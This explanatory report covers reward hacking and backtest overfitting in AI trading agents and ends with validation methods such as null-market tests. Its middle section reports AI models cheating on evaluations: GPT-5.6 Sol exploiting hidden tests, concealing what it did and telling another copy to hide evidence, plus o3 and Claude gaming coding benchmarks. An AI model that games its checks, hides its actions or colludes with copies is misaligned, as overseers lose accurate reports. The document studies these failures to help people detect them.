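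ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that AI trading arenas mostly lose money and tend to run only briefly. It quoted Jim Moran, co-founder of a data company, as saying that most are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. The founder of Nof1 told the outlet that giving a language model money and letting it trade is "not a thing yet", even though Nof1 sells a system for building trading agents.

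### Longer tests on past data

Because live tests are slow, some researchers have gone back to past data with stricter rules. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models 91 times through a rally, a bear market and a crash. The agent saw each headline only after the minute it was published, and Wang ran each period with and without identifying details.

Wang then separated what anybody would have earned from the same exposure to the market and to styles such as small companies from the rest of each return, called alpha, which might reflect skill. Exposure accounted for a median of 78% of the return, and no alpha was statistically significant. A lack of significance proves little over short periods, for the reasons above. But Wang also compared each decision with a random choice of shares from the same sector on the same day, and the models did no better than chance.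 This is stronger evidence because the comparison removes most of the market's movement.

When Wang repeated runs with the same model and changed only the seed, the returns in each pair differed by an average of 5.2 points. In LiveTradeBench, the stock returns of the best and worst of 21 models differed by only 4.5 points. The two studies cover different periods and markets, but the comparison gives little reason to trust LiveTradeBench's stock ranking.

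In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models each write code to score Chinese shares. Each model got feedback on 2022 and 2023, then had to freeze one strategy for 2024. The simulation deducted trading costs, including market impact. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat an equal investment in every share.

The final year was hidden from the feedback, but models released in 2026 were probably trained on text about the Chinese market in 2024. That should have helped them, so a success would have been hard to interpret. Their failure despite this likely advantage is more convincing, though it covers only one year.

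### Eighteen studies and six threats

Contests and new benchmarks say little about the backtests that are already in print. In November 2026 Xu and colleagues published an audit of 18 papers on language-model traders, and asked whether each one reports enough for a reader to believe its returns. They checked six threats:

- **Timing.** A paper must explain when each kind of input became available, and the order of signal and trade. MarketSenseAI updates company accounts as the reports come out, but doesn't say when the company descriptions it uses to find similar firms became available.
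- **Model memory.** A paper must identify each model version and show that its training ended before the test, or use some other control. CryptoTrade explains the cutoff of GPT-3.5 but also tests GPT-4 and GPT-4o.
- **Asset selection.** A paper must say how and when it chose its assets, and what happened to companies that left the market. FinCon considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods together, which nobody could have counted in advance.
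- **Costs.** A paper must charge a commission and at least one other cost, such as slippage. MarketSenseAI deducts five basis points per trade.
- **Configuration selection.** A paper must separate the choice of settings from the final test, or correct for the number of trials, and report at least three complete runs. FinMem chose its attitude to risk by the highest return in the test period itself.
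- **Market periods.** A paper must report separate results for at least two defined periods, such as a rising and a falling market.

| Threat | Studies it applies to | Full standard | Partly reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Asset selection | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Configuration selection and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
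| Market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

No study met the full standard on any of the first five threats. The audit's table counts six studies as meeting the standard on market periods, but its text lists only four and describes FinCon and TiMi as falling short.

The zeros reflect a strict standard. A paper gets the top mark only if it meets the standard in every relevant experiment, so one careless side experiment is enough to lose it. "Partly reported" is a broad label that covers both papers with most of the safeguards and papers that disclose having none, as ATLAS does for companies that dropped out of the market.

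The counts measure what papers report, so they can't show how much any return is inflated. A researcher may have handled the timing correctly without describing it, and a fully documented backtest may still contain a bug. Xu and colleagues did not rerun any of the systems. They chose the 18 papers to cover the main types of system, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

None of the trading evaluations corrected for the number of strategies tried, for example with a deflated Sharpe ratio. Of ten papers with real prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. A Sharpe ratio from a test shorter than a year has a standard error above 1, even if the researchers tried only one version.

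The audit also mentions a reproduction of TradingAgents by other researchers, on five shares over one year. The Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after, and one year is too short to distinguish either figure from zero. The drop between them is more informative because both figures come from the same trades, so luck mostly cancels out. However, Xu and colleagues could not reconstruct the figures from what was published.

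### Two larger reviews

*Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, June 2026) is a similar review of 30 studies chosen from 68 candidates. Yao and Zheng marked each item as fully reported, partly reported or not found. Their summary counts full and partial marks together, so the last column here comes from adding up the marks for individual studies.

| Item | Reported at least partly | Fully reported |
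|---|---|---|
| Dates of the data split, or other control on timing | 25 of 30 | 12 |
| Separate test data | 21 of 30 | 13 |
| Trading costs or turnover | 14 of 30 | 0 |
| When orders execute | 26 of 30 | 7 |
| Code, prompts or data | 18 of 30 | 7 |

Fourteen studies mentioned costs, but none gave enough detail for a reader to recalculate the profit. Order timing was reported better, though only seven studies stated it fully. The timing determines whether an agent traded at a closing price that it had to know before placing the order.

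Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, cover the most ground. Their survey first appeared in May, and the revised version includes work up to 30 September 2026. It lists 185 studies, of which 80 describe systems that produce trades and evaluate them. They collected these 80 in two batches:

| Item reported | First 19 studies | Later 61 studies | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split that respects time order | 2 | 48 | 50 |
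| Trading costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| Asset selection and survivorship | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| How orders execute | 11 | 36 | 47 |

The share of studies reporting costs rises from 5% in the first batch to 75% in the second. Xia and colleagues warn against concluding that the field improved within a few months, because they searched several databases for the first batch and only one for the second, and checked a sample of the first batch's coding more carefully. Reporting on how orders execute hardly changed, at 58% and 59%, although it would probably have improved too if the whole field had become more careful.

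In the three reviews, 50%, 47% and 59% of studies mention costs. These figures are not fully independent, because nine of the 18 papers in the November audit are also among Yao and Zheng's 30. Reviewers can also disagree about the same paper. Yao and Zheng found no treatment of costs in CryptoTrade, while Xu and colleagues found a proportional fee. The safest conclusion is that about half of papers on language-model trading mention costs, and few give enough detail to check them.

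### Strategies that nobody sees

All of this evidence comes from strategies that someone was willing to disclose. A firm with a profitable agent has good reason to keep it secret because publication invites competitors, and McLean and Pontiff's 32-point decline suggests how much profit that can cost. Private firms presumably hold the best records of how backtests compare with live trading but publish little of them, so the public record could leave out the agents that work.

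The record of live funds also leaves out many that failed. Suppose a company starts twenty funds whose expected return equals that of cash, and after a year closes every fund that has earned less than cash. About ten survive, and their average Sharpe ratio for that year is 0.8, entirely from luck. The survivors earned those returns with real money, but a live record can still mislead if it leaves out the closed funds. Quantopian is unusual because it kept its users' algorithms whether or not they worked.

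These gaps have opposite effects, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The contests tested general-purpose language models that worked from instructions, and the cohort studies covered rules and predictors that people had devised, so neither tested agents trained to maximize profit. Measuring how much training in a simulator inflates profit would require freezing a large number of trained agents, recording their backtests and trading every one of them for years, including the ones that lose.

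## Reward hacking in trading compared with games, robotics and coding

A well-known case of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way and none for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers expected the score to reflect racing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. Their reinforcement learning agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

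CoastRunners worked as its makers had built it, and the boat earned its points within the game's rules. The mistake was to use points as a substitute for racing. DeepMind (2020) describes this as a problem of reward shaping, which means giving an agent rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that the reward for each step equals the change in some quantity, such as the distance covered along the course. Leaving discounting aside, a boat that sails in a circle then gets no net reward from shaping, because it ends where it started. In CoastRunners, the boat earned points for three more targets on every lap of the lagoon.

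Trading rewards usually avoid this mistake. If each step pays the change in portfolio value, the rewards add up to the final value minus the starting value, and going in circles helps only if each circle makes the account richer. In a faulty simulator it can. The agent that traded on bid-ask bounce bought and sold the same share about 97 times a day, and the simulator added 0.10 to its account on every lap. (Trading rewards can also be wrong in the way the boat's was. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' manipulation experiment, the agent received a bonus for every share it bought.)

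OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. That is plausible because anybody can see that the boat isn't racing. False profit is much harder to spot in a list of trades.

### A simulated body that broke its physics

Robots break when they learn by trial and error, so researchers often train them in physics simulators first. In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, Nathan Lambert describes how his team trained an agent to control the half-cheetah, a simulated running body used as a standard test. They used model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a model of how its body moves and plans with it, and tuned the training settings automatically. The tuned agent broke the simulator, and DeepMind added the case to a collection of specification gaming examples.

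*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simpler case. A virtual body that was supposed to learn to walk used a simulator bug to slide along the ground. Rewarding forward movement was reasonable, but the simulated physics allowed a movement that a real body couldn't make. This is the closest parallel to a trading agent that profits from fills that would be impossible in a real market.

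The half-cheetah's training involved two searches, one for a good policy and one for good settings. If the second search ranks settings by simulated score, it favours settings that produce policies good at exploiting the simulator. Tuning a trading agent on simulated profit carries the same risk. People can also do the second search by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how researchers can overfit the reward function by adjusting it through trial and error.

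Lambert argues that the gap between simulation and reality prevents some of the worst exploits in robotics, whereas in digital settings the simulator and the real environment can be the same. Trading falls between the two. An exchange is digital and responds within milliseconds, but it doesn't fill orders the way a replay simulator does. A profit that depends on trading being free therefore disappears in the real market, but spoofing that fools simulated traders may also fool real ones.

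### Passing the tests without doing the task

Coding agents usually get their score from automatic tests, which a program can sometimes pass without doing what the user wanted. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this from the model's attempts at over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

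METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends enormously on how METR scores such attempts:

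| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that passing the tests is the same as doing the task. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. From other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR believes the model is not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions because of that review.)

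Reward hacking is harder to separate from legitimate success in a trading backtest than in a coding task. METR can mark a whole coding run as cheating, but a single purchase may earn money partly because the agent correctly predicted the price and partly because the simulator left out the bid-ask spread. Researchers can still re-score the same trades with the spread included.

Coding benchmarks also have a problem much like look-ahead leakage. Many of their tasks are real bugs that somebody later fixed, so the answer may be in the project's later history or on the web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain audited runs on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest setting, it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Its score dropped sharply when Jain's team sealed the project history and restricted internet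 access. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Drifting into a flaw or reading about it

Like the boat and the half-cheetah, a small trading network cannot represent the flaw it exploits. The cryptocurrency agents of Gort and colleagues took in 81 numbers, none of which described how the simulator fills an order, and produced ten orders. Training moves the network in small steps towards whatever actions have earned more reward.

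An agent that acts at random may never find a flaw that yields a profit only after ten particular actions in a row. With five choices at each step, it will get the sequence right about once in ten million attempts. By contrast, it can profit from bid-ask bounce on its first lucky purchase, so the network can learn to exploit it quickly.

A language model with access to the backtest code could read how the simulator fills orders and write down all ten actions at once. It could also set the trading fee to zero without changing the strategy. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to pay more attention to loopholes as models get better at solving problems.

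Instructions can also change a language model's behavior. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week project in which OpenAI's o3 model hacked the reward in all ten runs of a task, according to a language-model judge. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction with more context about the situation reduced the number to three in ten. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Rewording would have no effect on a trading network that reads only prices and indicators, because it receives no instructions.

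A model that can find an exploit may not use it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports experiments with about 750 coding problems whose tests had known weaknesses. Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these weaknesses very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

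A betting experiment also shows models missing an easy way to raise their score. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had language models bet through the 2023–24 season of English Premier League football. The reward was the change in the logarithm of the agent's money. Every model lost money on average, and the smallest average loss was 8%. The rules required at least one bet on each of about 120 matchdays but allowed bets of a penny. An agent that bet a penny each matchday would have lost at most about £1.20 of its £220, a better result than any model's average. The match results may also have been in the models' training text, but if so, the models still lost money on average.

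### Coding agents that inflate a backtest

There seems to be no documented case of a coding agent knowingly rigging a backtest to improve its score. The closest case, described in *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), looks like an unintentional mistake. In an early version of that system, one language-model agent wrote the inputs for a trading model and a second checked them for look-ahead leakage. The first proposed dividing the volume traded so far that day by a measure of daily volume. The second approved it because the description referred only to the past.

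However, the code divided by the current day's total volume. Suppose two million shares have traded by 11 a.m. The ratio is 0.5 if the day ends with four million shares traded and 0.2 if it ends with ten million, so a low ratio reveals that heavy trading is still to come. In live trading, the total would include only the trades so far, so the ratio would always be 1.

Guo and colleagues became suspicious because the predictions were far better than those from similar inputs. The result did not hold up on a clean re-split of the test data, and a manual audit then found the faulty denominator. Changing the dates alone should not have removed this leak, because it was present within every trading day. So either the re-split also changed something else, or the original result had a second problem. Guo and colleagues conclude that an agent reviewing another agent's code tends to miss the same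 errors. Their current system lets agents combine approved operations but not write this kind of code.

Models often make timing errors even when they gain nothing from them. In *Fin-RSI*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) asked 20 fairly small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, to program three standard trading rules. Without the researchers' helper library, 258 of the 451 programs that ran traded at the closing price they had just read. The models were graded on whether their positions matched a reference, not on profit, so there is no reason to think they were trying to inflate a backtest.

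This error can raise or lower the profit. It adds the preceding rise to the profit of a rule that buys after a price rise, and subtracts the preceding fall from the profit of a rule that buys after a fall. Other mistakes also have no obvious tendency to raise or lower profit. Quantpedia's *Guardrails Make the Researcher* describes an agent that was supposed to replicate a study of buying shares after steep falls but built a strategy that bought recent winners.

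A research system that keeps whatever improves the backtest keeps the errors that raise profit and discards the ones that lower it. The result can look like deliberate cheating even if every error was accidental. Guo and colleagues add that the system may store the inflated result as a success and build later experiments on it.

The same kind of loop also selects rules that did well by luck. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a rule for selling same-day options on a Nasdaq 100 fund, which a language model proposed on its thirteenth run. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 in the first test and 3.34 in the second, but only 0.26 on the final data. The final period lasted about six months, so an annualized ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, and the rule could still have some value. An earlier version of the system let the model write Python code, but Zhang switched to rules in a fixed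 form because code could express things that the evaluator was not designed to handle.

Nobody has documented a trading model knowingly rigging a backtest, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Proving it would require a record showing that the model recognized a flaw and used it anyway, and a trading firm has little reason to publish one. METR's findings make it plausible that a similar model would rig a backtest if its score depended on the result, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

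### The cases side by side

| Case | What was wrong | What exploited it | Could the agent represent the flaw? | How people found it | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Reward | Training | No | They watched it play | The same behaviour still scores in the same game |
| Half-cheetah | Dynamics | Training and the search for settings | No | They watched it move | A real body can't use a simulator bug |
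| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tests used as the reward | The model, during the task | Yes | METR checked for cheating | OpenAI reported related incidents from internal use |
| Trading network with free fills | Dynamics | Training | No | They charged the missing cost | It keeps trading and loses money |
| Volume input in Guo and colleagues | Data | Training, using an input that an agent wrote | Yes, but both agents missed it | They re-split the data and audited the code | The input carries no information |
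| Best of many backtests | Selection | The researcher | No | They tested it on new data | It earns its true average |

A coding agent's users may judge it by the same kind of tests that it learned to exploit, so cheating can keep earning it good results after deployment. METR says that GPT-5.6 Sol's undesirable behaviour included concealing what it had done, and that the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. Once a trading agent goes live, it is judged by real profit instead of simulated profit. It may trade exactly as before, but it loses any profit that existed only in the simulation.

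### Is backtest overfitting reward hacking?

Past profit is a proxy for future profit, just as points in CoastRunners were a proxy for racing. Optimizing either proxy weakens its link to the target. In the earlier example, a policy scored 9 points above average. Luck and simulator error contributed 4 points each, and nothing in the training process distinguished them. Past and future profit also rank some policies in opposite orders, which is enough to meet the formal definition of hackability.

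Reward hacking does not require intent, since the boat had none. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, instructs its judge to count both deliberate exploitation and "ordinary optimization" that settles on a misspecified proxy as reward hacking.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, treat hard-coding the test cases as a standard example of reward hacking. A hard-coded program contains the answers to the visible tests and fails on others. The agent that learned to sell at the exact peak of 1,000 training price series memorized answers in a very similar way. It relied on the same prices recurring, which happens in a replay simulator but not in a market.

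The luckiest of a hundred coin-flipping traders has used no bug and broken no rule, so METR's definition of cheating doesn't apply. The recorded profit is correct, but the researcher is wrong to treat it as evidence of skill. Another year of trading would produce a different winner, and more data would reduce the effect of luck on the results. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, by contrast, another training run could easily lead the agent back to circling the same lagoon, and more practice would only make it better at doing so.

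EleutherAI encountered the coding version of this problem. Some programs were honest attempts at the task but were incorrect, and they passed because the tests didn't cover enough cases. The researchers call these spurious hacks and have reduced their number in later versions of the dataset.

Luck and leaked information also differ in how well statistical tests detect them. *What survives honest evaluation?* planted an input that contained the next day's return. The resulting strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the data used for selection and 51.5 on later data, and it passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio test and the probability of backtest overfitting test. In the same study, a language model searched for strategies, and the Sharpe ratio of the best of its 102 recorded trials fell from 1.69 to 0.18 on later data. The deflated Sharpe ratio test had already rejected that strategy. Using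 one name for both problems may lead a researcher to expect one remedy to fix both.

The two sides are partly talking about different cases. "Reward hacking" fits well when an agent memorizes prices, because it has learned a behaviour its designers didn't want. The term doesn't help to explain or fix the problem when a fixed strategy, which learns nothing, wins a comparison by luck. If a researcher picks one trained agent from many, its result can be due partly to reward hacking and partly to luck. Sun and colleagues' returns-only language model is an example of how hard it can be to tell the two apart.

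Look-ahead leakage is easier to class as reward hacking, because the agent scores well by using information it was never supposed to have. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the term to medical prediction in *LeakBench*, where they audit agents for using information that would not be available when the prediction is made.

### Noise hides exploits, and losses expose some of them

In a game, a viewer can spot a hack such as a burning boat going in circles within seconds. In coding, a reader can often find a hack by looking at a single program. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld found that a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added very little. A trading strategy that profits by luck has no comparable flaw for a judge to find, because its code may be correct and its reasoning sensible.

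Real trading provides a check that the other cases lack, because a false profit eventually shows up as missing money. The bid-ask bounce agent would lose nearly 10% of the share's price on its first day. Smaller errors can take much longer to detect. If a simulator overstates an agent's return by 5 percentage points a year and the portfolio has a yearly volatility of 15%, the expected gap between simulated and live returns would take 36 years to reach two standard errors. By then, losing 5% a year would have left the account with less than 20% of what it could have been worth.

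Losses reveal an exploit only if it fails to make money in a real market. An agent that has learned to spoof may be profitable in live trading, and its account would show no sign of a problem until a regulator examined its orders.

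## What out-of-sample validation can offer agent training

Financial researchers have long tried to catch false backtests by testing strategies on data not used to build them. But a worthless strategy can pass such a test by luck. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, describe a strategy that buys shares with S as the third letter of their ticker symbol and bets against those with U. It worked on New York shares from 1963 to 1988 and did better from 1989 to 2015. It earned nearly 6% a year that exposure to the market and the usual investment styles couldn't explain.

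The strategy came from a search through thousands of letter combinations. Out of 1,000 worthless strategies, about 50 will pass a 5% significance test in the first period, and two or three of those will pass again in the second. Testing on later data protects against luck only if very few strategies are tested on it.

### Keeping the test period out of training

Training data can overlap with a test period even when the dates look separate. Suppose each example pairs one day's market data with the return over the next ten days, and the test begins on day 501. The training example from day 500 depends on prices up to day 510, so its ten-day return shares nine days with that of the first test example.

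López de Prado (2018), in *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, recommends purging, which means deleting every training example whose outcome extends into the test period. Here that removes days 491 to 500. If some training data come from after the test, he also adds an embargo, which excludes the days just after the test from training. With 1,000 observations, a 5% embargo covers 50 of them. The embargo helps because an indicator computed over the past 30 days still includes test prices for a month after the test ends.

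A trading agent's reward can make its training data overlap with the test period. Sun and colleagues rewarded their language model for ten-day returns, so training for a model like theirs should stop ten trading days before the test period.

A single test period can also be unusually kind to an agent. López de Prado's combinatorial method gets more out of the same history:

1. Cut the data into six blocks in time order.
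2. Train on four blocks and test on the other two, with purging and an embargo at the borders.
3. Repeat this for all 15 ways of choosing the two test blocks.
4. Each block now has five sets of test results, so join them into five complete paths from the first block to the last.

If the five paths differ widely, the agent's performance depends heavily on which data it trained on. But the paths aren't independent histories, because a crash in the third block appears in all of them. In 14 of the 15 splits, the agent also trains on some data from after a period it trades, which no real trader can do. The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten splits, testing the 50 settings that Gort and colleagues tried takes 500 training runs per algorithm.

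### Recording every trial

Corrections for luck, such as the deflated Sharpe ratio, need a record of what the researcher tried, and people tend to undercount their tests. In one example from Arnott and colleagues, a researcher with 20 variables also tests two combinations of them and counts 22 tests, although there were 190 possible pairs. In another, a researcher starts on a list of 20 variables, stops because the first one succeeds, and claims to have run one test.

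What counts as a trial depends on how the researcher selects a result. Xu and colleagues describe a language-model trader with four possible prompts and three memory settings, with each of the 12 combinations run five times. A researcher who picks the combination with the best average chooses from 12 candidates, while one who picks the best single run chooses from 60. Xu and colleagues want researchers to log failed candidates, changes made after somebody looked at the returns, and decisions to stop.

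The easiest way to keep such a log is to have the evaluation program write it. Each time the program returns a score, it can save the settings, seed, checkpoint, and versions of the data and simulator, so nobody has to remember which runs mattered. The log will be missing any trials run before it was started.

Even a complete log can lead researchers to underestimate luck. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) tuned a standard prediction method on pure noise, trying 400 settings. By a measure based on correlations, these amounted to only 2.9 independent trials. But the best setting looked about as good as the best of 50 independent strategies in a similar experiment, and 88% of the searches produced a "significant" winner.

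He traces part of the gap to the step from predictions to trades. Two models can make nearly the same predictions and still trade on different days if each trades only when its prediction is strong. In one simulation, a set of predictions counted as 1.2 independent trials, but the trades based on them counted as 3.3. For a trading agent, it is therefore safer to calculate the number of independent trials from trading returns and treat the result as a minimum.

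### A test period wears out

If a model fails its test and the researcher revises it until it passes, the test period has become training data. Abbade and Costa let a search program choose settings by the best "out-of-sample" Sharpe ratio across all passes through the training data. This made the "out-of-sample" period a validation period, so they needed to reserve 2025 for the final evaluation.

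Very little feedback is enough to make a test unreliable. Suppose a researcher has 100 strategies with independent returns and true Sharpe ratios of zero, and learns only whether each one made money in the test year. About 50 did, with an average Sharpe ratio of 0.8. If the researcher splits the money equally among those 50, their independent gains and losses partly cancel, and the portfolio's ratio for that year rises to 0.8 × √50, or about 5.6, although its true ratio is zero. The best single strategy would have had a ratio of about 2.5 that year.

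*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to use one test set many times. A program compares each candidate's training score with its test score. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. Otherwise, it reports the test score with random noise added, and it can do this only a fixed number of times before the test set needs replacing.

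This method works best with many independent test cases from a source that doesn't change. Market returns do change, and a Sharpe ratio from one year of data has a standard error of 1 even before the program adds noise. The method is better suited to coding tasks or game levels, because developers can produce thousands of them.

The cleanest rule is to fix the test period in advance and use it once, but researchers still know roughly what happened in it. Anyone designing a strategy today knows that banks collapsed in 2008. Arnott and colleagues suggest testing on newly digitized records, such as company accounts from the 1920s, although people know that history too. They conclude that only live trading is truly out-of-sample.

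A strict final test will also reject some good strategies. Nikolopoulos simulated markets in which a large price move tends to continue the next day. When the effect followed every move of more than one standard deviation, a strong version of it had a pass rate of 100%. When it followed only moves of more than three standard deviations, the pass rate was 6.5%, barely above chance. The test covered about 1,000 days, and moves that large happen about three times in that period.

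### Why a profit from false fills passes every test

All these precautions limit what the agent and its designers can learn from the test data, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. Purging doesn't affect the agent that traded on bid-ask bounce, because its profit doesn't depend on any overlap between training and test data. It earns roughly the same on every combinatorial path. If it was the only agent trained, the log contains one trial, so there is no selection among trials to correct for. It also passes a final test on untouched data, because the simulator still fills its orders at the last recorded price.

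More test data makes this problem worse because it strengthens the apparent evidence for the bounce agent. After one month of testing, the agent has a t-ratio of about 90, whereas a real strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs years of testing to look convincing. A researcher who trusts out-of-sample tests would therefore prefer the bounce agent to any agent that doesn't exploit the simulator.

To expose the false profit, the test has to change something the profit depends on, by using a market where there is nothing to earn, a simulator with different rules for filling orders, or real trading.

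### The null-market test

In a null market, no strategy can have an expected profit, so an agent that keeps making money there has found something that shouldn't exist. The test works like this:

1. Freeze the agent, along with the code that prepares its inputs and fills its orders.
2. Replace the recorded prices with artificial ones whose true value is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount.
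3. Run the agent for many simulated years.
4. Treat a significant average gain as evidence of an exploit or a leak.

A simulator can easily generate centuries of data, so this test can detect flaws that would take far too long to detect with real data. An 80% chance of detecting an exploit that adds only 0.2 to the Sharpe ratio, for example, requires about 155 years of data. Training a new agent from scratch in the null market is also worthwhile, because the frozen agent may never have encountered a flaw that a new agent would find when flaws are the only source of profit.

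The artificial prices need to include whatever the exploit depends on. If they follow a plain random walk with no bid-ask bounce, the last recorded price is a fair price, so the bounce agent earns nothing and passes the test. Once the designer adds the bounce, the agent earns 0.10 per round trip and fails.

Nikolopoulos reruns the whole research process, including the choice of model, in five artificial markets. One is plain noise, two have different volatility patterns, one has bid-ask bounce, and one has returns driven by a common factor. He tests prediction methods rather than reinforcement learning agents, but the procedure can be applied directly to them.

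The test still misses several of the flaws that produce false profits:

| Flaw | Would the agent profit in a null market? |
|---|---|
| Orders fill at the last recorded price | Yes, if the prices bounce |
| Limit orders fill as if first in the queue | Yes, if the market has an order book |
| The impact formula allows profitable round trips | Yes, if the agent makes such trips |
| A coding error lets inputs use later prices | Yes |
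| The simulator leaves out fees or market impact | No |
| The data contain revised accounts or a list of survivors | No |
| A language model remembers what happened | No |
| The agent was the luckiest of many | No |

Testing an agent in a null market, where prices are unpredictable, does not reveal costs missing from the simulator. Leaving out costs only exaggerates the profit from correct predictions, and there is no such profit in a null market. An agent that places orders large enough to be ruinous in a real market will therefore break even on average and pass the test.

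If an audit uses five null markets with a 5% failure threshold in each, a process that exploits no flaw would still fail at least one about 23% of the time, so Nikolopoulos uses 1% in each. But as he writes the rule, each threshold is set from the audited process's own results in that market. A process that exploits a flaw in every run would therefore raise its own threshold and usually pass. Comparing the average profit over many runs with zero avoids this.

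A failure also doesn't show what caused it, as Xu and colleagues note, and it may be a false alarm. Running the agent again on new artificial prices should show whether it is, because a real exploit will remain profitable.

Null markets can also help explain an agent's behaviour. Nikolopoulos trained a neural network to trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500. It held a position 69% of the time in calm markets and 89% in volatile ones. In 30 artificial markets with nothing to predict, the same process also held a position more often when volatility rose, going from 69% of the time to 79%. Larger price swings had pushed the network's scores past its fixed trading threshold more often, so trading more in volatile markets need not reflect skill at spotting opportunities.

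Like any other test, a null market can become less reliable with repeated use. If developers know exactly how strong the bounce will be, they can adjust an agent until it passes. Nikolopoulos suggests drawing the strength at random, publishing some of the draws for development and keeping others private for the audit. This prevents tuning to a known value, but it doesn't help with a kind of flaw that none of the artificial markets contains.

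### A simulator built by somebody else

A second simulator makes missing costs easier to find. The policy discussed earlier was expected to score 5 points above average on new data, but 4 of those points came from simulator error. In a second simulator with unrelated errors, it would be expected to score 1 point above average, which is its true performance. If the two simulators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be expected to score 3 points above average.

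The second simulator should therefore share as little as possible with the first. If two teams both assume instant fills, their simulators will produce the same false profit, however different the code. In Byrd's minABIDES experiments, strategies suited to ABIDES-like markets lost money, which shows how much a change of simulator can matter.

Xu and colleagues recommend a two-stage comparison. The researcher first applies the new costs to the trades the agent already made, keeping order sizes fixed. The researcher then reruns the agent so the costs can change its cash and later decisions. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones the profit depends on.

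When the two simulators give different results, someone has to check both against real orders, such as those Albers and colleagues placed on Binance, to find out which is right. If the researcher starts choosing agents by their score in the second simulator, its errors will affect the choice too.

### Random or pessimistic costs

Designers can also vary trading costs during training. In the bid-ask example, each round trip earned 0.10 in the simulator, and the missing cost was 0.20. If every training episode has a random charge between 0 and 0.30 per round trip, the trade loses 0.05 on average, and an agent that can't tell the episodes apart will learn to avoid it. If the charges range only from 0 to 0.10, the trade still gains 0.05 on average, and the agent keeps making it.

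An agent with a memory could make a few trades to discover the trading cost, then continue only if it is low. It would then have learned from the random costs to look for the episodes with the worst simulator error.

Overestimating costs is less risky than underestimating them. In the impact example, where the constant Y in the square-root law was 1, the best order was 1% of daily volume, for a profit of $667. A designer who assumed that Y was 1.5 would choose an order of 0.44% and still make about $494. One who assumed 0.5 would choose 4% and lose $2,667. Overestimating costs means missing some profit, which nobody sees, so there will often be pressure to lower the assumed costs.

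### From paper trading to real money

In paper trading, the agent receives live prices but sends its orders to a simulator. The agent can't have seen the future prices, and researchers can't choose it by results that don't exist yet. But the fills are still simulated, so the bounce agent would do just as well if the simulator filled its orders at the last price.

Trading even a small amount of real money tests whether the simulated fills are realistic. Within minutes, the bounce agent would start losing 0.10 per share on each round trip. Market impact is harder to measure this way because small orders barely move the price.

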